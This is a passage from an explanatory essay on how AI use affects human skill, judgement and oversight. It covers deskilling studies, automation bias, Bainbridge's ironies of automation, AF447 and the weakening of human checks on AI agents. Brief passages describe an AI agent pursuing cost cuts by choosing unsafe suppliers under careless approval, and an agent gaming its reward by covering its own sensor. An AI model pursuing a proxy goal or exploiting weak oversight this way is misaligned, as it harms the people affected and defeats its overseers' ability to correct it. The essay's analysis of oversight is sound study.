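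Both studies' findings could be true. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost ability. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could hide some deskilling.

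Two other studies count against a general loss of skill. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors whose detection rates were already high kept improving in their unaided work during three years when they also used AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally, but the study assessed only six doctors. Neither study assigned doctors to AI at random.

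*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That is weak evidence that AI makes experts lose their skills. It is more plausible, though still unproven, that experts who rely on AI for part of the week look less carefully the rest of the time.

### Brain recordings and surveys

Some widely reported studies are much weaker evidence than these trials. In the best of them, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while a headset recorded their brains' electrical activity. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of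 the other groups.

The failure to quote is good evidence that people remember little of a text they did not compose. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, because people doing less work should show less activity even if they could do more. To look for a lasting effect, Kosmyna and colleagues had people switch methods in a final session. Those who had previously used ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity than people who were used to writing alone. But only nine people made that switch, and they were writing alone for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already practised it.

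Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and other knowledge work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey is useful evidence about when people remember making an effort, but it doesn't show whether they lost any ability, because Lee and colleagues did not test what anyone could do without AI.

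Michael Gerlich (2025) went further, claiming that AI use may weaken critical thinking. In his survey of 666 people in Britain, those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a strong correlation of about −0.68. This is the most alarming result of the three studies. But Gerlich surveyed people only once, so the survey cannot show which came first, and it is weaker evidence of an effect of AI than the other two studies. People who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more often, and age or education could affect both AI use and critical thinking.

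### What a study of long-term effects would need

Researchers have not yet followed people through years of ordinary chatbot use with regular tests of what they can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the two main kinds of evidence cannot fill this gap. Controlled experiments can measure whether people form a skill, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have. A company's logs might show that a junior programmer finished twice as many tasks this year, but not whether she could have finished any of them alone.

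A better study would first test people without AI, then randomly assign them to different conditions for a year or more and retest them several times. It would need a comparison group over the same period, because learners improve with experience, workloads change and patients differ from one season to the next. Some tests should come weeks after people last used AI, and researchers should record how quickly any lost skill returns with practice, since a doctor who recovers in two days has a different problem from one who needs retraining. The tests should also reward effort, so that researchers can distinguish people who cannot do a task from people who are not trying.

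Such a study would have to be large. If regular use of AI lowered doctors' unaided detection rate from 28.4 to 25.4 per cent, half the fall in Poland, researchers would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. That is several times as many as the Polish study had. They would need even more to allow for the tendency of results from the same doctor to be similar.

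The hardest part of a large, long trial may be finding people who will go without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent, and the researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and checked recordings of participants' screens. Nobody could check the screens of thousands of people for a year. A more practical trial would give everyone an assistant and randomly assign whether it offers answers or hints first. This would not show how people would have fared without AI, but it would test whether hints protect their skills, which comparisons between self-chosen groups cannot do.

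## Accepting answers without checking them

People whose skills are intact can still adopt a machine's mistakes if they do not check its work. Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. They call it automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. For example, a pharmacist might dispense ten times the usual dose because the software recommended it, even though the patient's chart shows the right dose. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not report it. A nurse might overlook a patient's laboured breathing because no alarm has sounded.

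Following bad advice does not always show bias. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong dose from software with a long record of suggesting the right one has made a mistake, but her trust was justified if nothing in the patient's chart contradicted the dose. She shows bias if evidence against the dose was available and she ignored it or did not look for it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. The term describes how someone arrives at an answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. An office worker who copies correct answers all day without thinking has surrendered but made no errors. A doctor who notices a shadow on a scan, thinks about it for ten minutes and wrongly decides that the software must know better shows automation bias, but she has not surrendered,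 because she reasoned about the scan herself. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually better may be the best policy.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, tested for surrender in three experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

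In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent.

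People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when its advice was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They also rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

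In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered scores with and without the chatbot, but frequent users' scores depended on the quality of its advice about as much with the limit as without it. Without the limit, they solved 80.0 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong. With the limit, they solved 71.3 per cent when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong.

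In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without pay or feedback, but still followed more than half of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

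### Was it a mistake to trust the chatbot?

These results sound alarming, but they look different when one averages over right and wrong advice. The chatbot was right about half the time.

| Condition | Solved alone | Solved with access to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
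| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time usually left people slightly better off. If people had used it in the same way whatever its quality, access in the first experiment would have lowered their scores only if it had been right less than about 36 per cent of the time. The advantage disappeared when people had pay and feedback, because they then did much better alone. (That comparison is rough, since each person in the second and third experiments solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.)

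People also had good reason to expect right answers, because chatbots usually solve familiar puzzles like these. This one failed only because the researchers had instructed it to. Users can reasonably believe a source they know is normally reliable if they see no sign that someone has tampered with it.

The figure of 79.8 per cent probably also overstates how often people deferred. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people even without advice, and people working alone got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot must have already had the same answer in mind. Shaw and Nave counted everyone who opened the chat and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered. They did not observe how hard anyone had thought, so someone who checked the advice carefully but made a mistake would also count.

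Shaw and Nave's interpretation still has some support, because the answers were easy to check. Adding two prices, for example, is enough to catch the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. People who received pay and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often, which suggests that many of the others could have caught the errors but did not try. But feedback also showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, so part of the increase may have come from lower trust in it. Because Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

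The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because people got about half of the puzzles wrong, although relying on a source they have not checked may reasonably make people feel surer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers were rewarded. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong. With a reliable AI, people would often be right to stop saying "I don't know", but nobody has tested whether they would do so to the same degree.

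Shaw and Nave's experiments show that many people accept answers they could easily have checked, but not that accepting a chatbot's answers is usually unwise.

### What people accept in real conversations

Most questions that people bring to chatbots have no answer key. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations gives some idea of how people take advice on such questions. Claude models rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user on a four-step scale, from none to severe. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorting beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each.

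Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations about software, but in about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle. In these, users typically asked Claude for a verdict on somebody's character or for the exact words to send. Some asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, used them with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction. Users seldom pushed back, least of all when Claude passed moral judgement. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with this rather than manipulating them.

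That conclusion is partly built into the method, because a conversation counted as having moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements if the user regularly left such judgements to Claude. The study shows that the pattern exists and roughly how common it is, but not how often people accept advice in ordinary conversations. A transcript also cannot show whether a user later thought the advice over or asked a friend.

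Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in about 1 in 5,600 they appeared to have done something that did not fit their values. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot. Users who regretted an action rated their conversations worse than average, but users who had adopted false beliefs rated theirs better than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

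In the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because people had begun to trust Claude more or because different people were leaving ratings.

### Bainbridge's ironies

If the main problem were laziness, people who are paid to supervise machines should do much better than casual users of chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why even skilled and willing supervisors may fail. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied how operators control industrial plants. Her central argument has four premises:

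1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, especially the rare cases in which something goes wrong.
2. Those cases demand more skill than routine work does.
3. People keep their skill and knowledge by using them often and seeing the results.
4. Automation takes away the routine work in which they used to do this.

So the better the automation, the less prepared people will be when it fails. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants were "riding on their skills" as former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

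Besides skill, an operator who takes over needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of this, but someone who responds to an alarm may have to act within seconds. People also cannot watch for rare faults for long. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring operators to log the readings does not solve this, she observed, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

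Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the person monitoring a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than people do, and then asks a person to confirm that the decisions are right. The person does not have time to repeat the computer's work, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to check the result.

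Even if Bainbridge is right, automation may make a plant safer overall. Suppose operators running a plant by hand face 100 emergencies and handle 5 of them badly. With automation there are only 10 emergencies, but the operators are out of practice and handle 2 badly. Each emergency is now four times as likely to be handled badly, but the total number handled badly has fallen by more than half. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to expect people to perform poorly in emergencies and to prepare for it, for instance by having operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift.

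### Air France flight 447

A well-known example is the crash of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, found that ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes shortly after the captain had left the cockpit. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protections against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

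The case fits Bainbridge's premises closely. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude and that neither co-pilot had trained to do so. The co-pilots had practised stalls in a simulator, but only at low altitude and when they knew the warning was coming. The BEA concluded that training practices limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. The co-pilots may never have had the chance to develop the skill of flying by hand at high altitude, rather than having lost it.

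The stall warning also misled them. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated their readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the plane was still stalling. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. An alarm normally stops when the danger has passed, so the silence may have encouraged the wrong action.

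The pilots do not deserve all the blame. Their displays listed many consequences of the fault but never showed that the airspeed readings had failed. Crews in earlier incidents had also treated stall warnings as false alarms. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, and both companies said they would appeal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, who faulted the lower court for ignoring the causal chain that led to the pilots' actions. The judge's criticism is compatible with Bainbridge's argument that operators' failures stem from the way designers and managers arrange their work.

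### Where the two fears meet

AI agents put many more people in the position of Bainbridge's operators. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading what she approves, which is called approval fatigue. It also produces plans, intermediate results and actions faster than she can review them, much as Wiener feared in 1960. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

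Mitchell and colleagues support their claim that abilities weaken partly with brain recordings of people writing essays with ChatGPT, which are poor evidence of lasting harm. But their argument about overload does not depend on anyone losing a skill, because even an expert at full ability cannot carefully read thousands of steps in a few minutes.

A loss of human thinking can make faulty machine goals more dangerous, because people can correct a system's goals only if somebody can judge its work. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut the cost of supplies, and the agent starts choosing suppliers with poor safety records. The manager approves every order because the totals look good. She could stop or correct the agent at any time, but she has no reason to until she looks at the orders and sees what is wrong with them.

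Careless approval may also help create the fault. Developers train AI systems partly on people's reactions to them. If the manager's approvals went into that training, the system would learn that people want unsafe suppliers. Mitchell and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. Outside testers or monitoring software may still catch what a manager misses, so the danger is greatest where only the user checks the system's answers.

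The European Union's AI Act relies on human checks for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias. They object that rules like these barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

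Their objection is strong. An employer can warn a recruiter about automation bias and give her the authority to overrule the software. But if she has 40 seconds for each application and the software is nearly always right, she will probably approve whatever it suggests. Even Shaw and Nave's participants, who were paid for accuracy and got immediate feedback, followed most of the wrong advice they saw. A regulator could measure how well a check works by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the overseers catch. It would have to plant few, since Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system whose failure rate someone has artificially raised.

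### Should people stop checking?

The best evidence that it may be better to drop the human check altogether comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, while results were more favourable in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

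The likely reason is that people do not know when to overrule the machine. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people solved only 71.0 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was right, although they would have solved all of these by always copying it. Checking can also distract people from their own work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. AI now outperforms the person checking it on many more tasks, which strengthens the case for dropping the check.

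But these experiments measure average accuracy on tasks where researchers already know the right answer. They do not test whether people can notice that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, or that it has become less reliable since anyone last tested it. They also do not give extra weight to rare disasters, so the average can hide a single error that does more harm than all the others combined.

It makes sense to drop routine human approval where tests have shown that the machine is better and where its mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A token check may then be worse than none, because it wastes people's time and leads others to believe that somebody is examining the decisions. Checking a random sample thoroughly would be more useful. An overseer with ten hours to check 1,000 decisions could spend 36 seconds on each, or choose 50 at random and spend 12 minutes on each. If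 the system's error rate had risen from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, she should expect about five errors among the 50 instead of one or none, and she would have time to recognise them.

Spot checks need fewer people than routine approval does, but those people must be able to judge the work without the machine, and they need opportunities to practise. Spot checks also come too late for irreversible decisions. For failures too fast for any operator to handle, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the process "should not be built".

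## What it would mean to think like a machine

The warning attributed to Sydney Harris, that people will begin to think like computers, could mean several things. Someone who thinks like a machine might:

- see herself as a machine;
- treat a question as real only if somebody can calculate the answer;
- behave in ways that make her easy for machines to read or rate;
- pursue a score in place of the goal behind it;
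- use strategies that a machine discovered.

A person can do any of these without the others. A Go player can study a computer's openings without believing that she is a computer, and a manager who has never used AI can care only about sales figures.

### Seeing oneself as a machine

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords and turned people's statements into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his later explanation that he wanted to create a "powerful illusion" of intelligence while telling everyone how the trick worked. Weizenbaum spent much of the next decade arguing against the conclusions people drew about themselves from such programs.

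Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, argued that a technology's side effects can matter more than its direct ones. The microscope let people see microorganisms, which helped lead to the germ theory of disease. That theory undermined the belief that God sent illness as a punishment, and so changed how people saw themselves. Weizenbaum feared that the computer would change their self-image again, by leading them to see themselves as clockwork.

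Weizenbaum's main example was Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon described an ant crossing a beach. Its path twists, but the ant may only be heading home and going around obstacles, so most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon proposed the same about people, in a passage Weizenbaum quotes: "A man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple." Simon discussed only thinking, but he believed the idea held for the whole person.

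Weizenbaum agreed that simple laws govern computers, but denied that people must therefore be just as simple. He argued that if Simon were right, nobody could understand a person as autonomous, "as an individual with deeply internalized values". He then asked "How does one insult a machine?", given that an insult makes sense only if there is somebody to mind it.

Simon's book contains an answer to this, which is that science makes marvels comprehensible without making them less marvellous, because it is also a wonder that simple parts can produce something so complex. His argument seems stronger. A person might consist of simple mechanisms and still hold values, be bothered by insults and act on reasons, just as a novel written with only 26 letters can be subtle. Weizenbaum showed that people are more than the simplest machines, but not that a mechanical explanation of a person rules out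 autonomy.

The risk, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings". He held that human nature is not fixed. Christianity, for example, taught people to see heroism as a sign of pride and self-sacrifice as goodness. If people began to think of themselves as digital devices, they might change again and come to resemble those devices. Dreyfus thought machines could never become like people, so any resemblance would have to come from people changing.

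Dreyfus believed that skilled people mostly respond to a whole situation without following rules. The danger of thinking like a machine is therefore clearest when someone stops trusting whatever she cannot put into rules. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any reading changes. If she has come to think of knowledge as a list of facts that a computer could store, she may dismiss what she senses.

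Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already answered Dreyfus's earlier papers in 1968. In the excerpt published by Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he sympathised with people who feared for humanity's traditional image of itself, but would not excuse technical confusion because its author meant well. Papert was right to separate that fear from the technical argument, because Dreyfus could be wrong about what machines can do and still be right that people change to fit their picture of themselves.

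Some people do hold this view. Vallor writes that if someone at a large lecture on AI points out that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, another person will probably reply in all seriousness, "But so are we." But audiences at AI lectures are unusual, so her experience does not show how many other people agree.

It is also unclear how much harm the belief does. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheated more after reading a short text that called free will an illusion. When Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people in 2020, they found no reliable effect. Reading one short text is a weak test of a belief that somebody might hold for life, but the result suggests people can accept a mechanical account of themselves and behave much as before. Weizenbaum himself thought that ideas from computing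 could enlarge people's view of the world, as long as people did not use those ideas to explain everything.

### Counting only what one can calculate

In a 1955 speech, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described another way of thinking like a machine, which he called calculative thinking. It takes certain conditions and purposes as given and works out how to get results. It need not involve numbers, so a general who plans a campaign in words is also calculating. Meditative thinking considers what things mean, including the purposes that calculation takes for granted. Heidegger thought people needed both. He feared that technology would dazzle them until calculation seemed the only way to think, and he considered this a greater danger than a third world war.

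Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to compare two jobs. It marks the first job 9 out of 10 for pay, 6 for interest and 5 for free time, and the second job 6, 7 and 8. It then weights the marks and adds them up, as Samuel's program did with the features of a checkers position. If pay counts for 50 per cent, interest for 20 and free time for 30, the first job wins by 7.2 to 6.8. If pay and free time each count for 40 per cent, the second wins by 7.0 to 6.8. The calculation is useful because it shows her how the choice depends on the weights, but it cannot determine how much free time is worth to her. She would be thinking like a machine in Heidegger's sense if she asked only for the standard weights.

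Dreyfus would doubt that the woman with two job offers has any weights to find. He argued that people do not check the world against a list of needs, but often learn what they needed only when something satisfies them. Before a man falls in love, he does not need that particular woman, but afterwards he sees her as what his life had lacked. The woman choosing a job may likewise discover what she wants from work only after she starts one.

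Weizenbaum's 1976 book drew a similar line between deciding and choosing, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is a computation that someone could program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. Berry traces part of this thinking to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who complained that the makers of American policy in Vietnam "did not judge; they calculated".

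Weizenbaum concluded that people should not leave legal or psychiatric judgements to computers, even if computers could sometimes get them right. In a passage that Berry quotes, he wrote that computers would always reach those correct judgements "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared the predictions of psychologists, doctors and other professionals with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the professionals did much better in only a small minority of the studies. A psychiatrist who refuses on principle to use a formula may therefore harm patients.

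But an accurate prediction is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose a formula correctly gives each of five prisoners a 20 per cent chance of committing another serious crime if released. Keeping all five in prison should prevent about one of them from offending, but it also means detaining about four people who would not have committed another serious crime. A better formula would change these numbers, but somebody would still have to judge whether preventing the crimes justified detaining the others. Weizenbaum's distinction is sound if it separates predicting from judging what matters, but it is a poor reason to distrust arithmetic.

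In 1972, Weizenbaum thought people were already losing sight of such questions. He complained that when people heard that large databases threatened privacy, they asked what technology would make the databases safe, and few asked whether anyone needed them. Vallor described a more recent example in an interview with Nautilus. When she told a leader in the effort to build human-level AI that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's values conflict and do not fit on one scale, the leader replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math."

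These examples show that some people think this way, but not that AI is making it more common. A chatbot could make it less common, since the woman with two job offers can ask it what makes work worth doing, which she couldn't ask a spreadsheet.

### Performing for a machine

People may also act like machines because the systems around them reward it, an idea that the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger develop in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018). The mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether a questioner could tell its answers from a person's. Frischmann and Selinger reverse the test and ask when a person's behaviour can no longer be distinguished from a simple machine's.

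One of their main examples is the online contract. Almost everyone clicks "I agree" without reading the terms. This is sensible, because the terms would take too long to read and the user can't change them. But the website's designers created those conditions, and Frischmann and Selinger worry that such designs train people to respond automatically elsewhere. This last claim most needs evidence, because someone may click through fifty contracts a year and still think hard about which school to choose for her child.

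There is better evidence that people adjust their behaviour when they expect a machine to judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They then described their approach on scales from 1 to 7.

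| Average rating | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|
| How analytical their approach would be | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| How intuitive their approach would be | 4.20 | 4.82 |
| How far the assessor favours analytical qualities | 5.79 | 4.19 |

The researchers think people describe themselves as more analytical to AI assessors because they expect AI to value analysis over feeling and intuition. Their statistical analysis supports this, although they measured people's expectations and did not vary them. They also advertised two identical jobs on a freelancing website, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants showed a similar difference, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment to the two jobs. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), the same team warns employers that candidates play down empathy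 and creativity as well as intuition.

These are mostly self-descriptions, so they do not show that anyone thought differently. One of the studies suggests that the change is easy to reverse. Goergen and colleagues asked people to describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. Those who moved from a human assessor to an AI became more analytical in their answers, and those who moved the other way became less so. They seem to have tailored their answers to whoever they thought was assessing them.

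In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30 per cent. Half the workers knew that ChatGPT would judge them, and the other half expected a human. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds. They were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, including chatbots. Their captions were slightly worse than the other group's captions of the same length, whether humans or an AI graded them.

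That last comparison is less certain because the assessor affected how much people wrote, so captions of equal length may come from different kinds of workers in the two groups. But the differences in length and time are clear, and they suggest people took less care when they expected no human to read the result.

People have always adapted to their judges, and doing so for an interview does not by itself change how they think. The more immediate harm is to the accuracy of the assessment. An employer who wants a patient, tactful manager may reject an applicant who hid those qualities because she thought software would not value them. Goergen and colleagues point out that laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI may make this more common, because applicants can adapt to an AI assessor only if they know or suspect that there is one. Applicants' own thinking could suffer if a performance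 repeated for years became a habit, which experiments lasting a few days cannot detect.

### Taking the score for the goal

A person who performs for a machine may still know what she cares about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how she could lose track of it through a process he calls value capture. She starts with values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out. She then enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version takes over her reasoning about what to do.

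For example, a man buys a fitness tracker because he wants to be healthy and enjoy the outdoors. The tracker counts steps. A year later, he paces around the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, and he has given up swimming because it doesn't add to the count. He resembles the agent that put a bucket over its head so that it would see fewer dry tomato plants, but unlike the agent, he once had the real goal and replaced it with the step count.

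Value capture differs from merely responding to an incentive. A teacher who drills pupils for a test because she would otherwise lose her job may resent it. She is captured only if she comes to believe that test scores are what teaching is for. Value capture is therefore hard to observe. In a study of American law school rankings, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that schools had moved scholarship money from applicants in financial need to those with high test scores. This is strong evidence that scores change what institutions do, but weaker evidence about anyone's values, because a dean might have made the change reluctantly to protect the school.

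Nguyen recognizes that scores are attractive because they are clear, motivate people, and let strangers compare results. But a number that means the same to everyone has to leave out what only some people know or care about. A law school's rank cannot reflect that one applicant wants to defend tenants and another wants to live near her parents. Before rankings became popular, applicants had more reason to ask what they wanted from a school. An applicant who simply aims for the highest-ranked school that will take her is using a magazine's criteria instead of working out her own.

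Much of this happened without AI, but AI could extend it to activities that used to be too expensive to score. In the caption experiment, Almog and colleagues paid three graduate students $6,480 in total to grade all the captions, which took them an average of 54 hours each. Grading by AI cost $11.67 and took a day's work on a script. At that price, an employer could score every email for friendliness, and a parent could score every bedtime story for vocabulary. Some of these scores would help people improve. But people might start writing for the score because they always see it, and think less about the friendship or the child's enjoyment, which aren't scored.

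### Learning a machine's strategies

Thinking like a machine can also make people better at something they care about, as it has in Go and chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Some of its moves looked like mistakes to expert commentators, and professionals began to study how such programs played.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program rated best. Players' decisions became significantly better after AlphaGo appeared. Players also departed from earlier human games more often, and their new moves became better too.

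The researchers could not run an experiment in which some players had no exposure to AlphaGo, so something else may have contributed. Their measure also counts a move as good if a program rates it highly. A player who had memorised a program's openings would score well without knowing why they work, and might even have copied the moves that were new to human play.

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas. They used AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which had learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. They searched its neural network for patterns that guided its choice of moves, and kept those that were unusual in human play and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions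 that called for the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions.

The study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be due to practice with this kind of puzzle. But because the positions were new, the grandmasters could not succeed by remembering particular moves. Hills defines understanding partly by the ability to draw the right conclusion in a similar case, and they seem to have gained some of that ability from a program that could not explain itself in words.

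This result differs from that of the pupils in Turkey who copied answers from a plain chatbot and then did worse in the exam. Go professionals and grandmasters know their game deeply, and they have to play tournaments without a computer, so an idea is useful to them only if they can apply it alone. The program is also designed to do what they are trying to do, which is to win. Few other activities have such a clear goal. A manager who borrowed a machine's negotiating tactics might win more concessions but lose her suppliers' trust.

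Not everyone found the improvement in play reassuring. When Lee retired in 2019, his skill had not faded, but AI had changed what being the best meant to him. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### If minds are computers, is anything lost?

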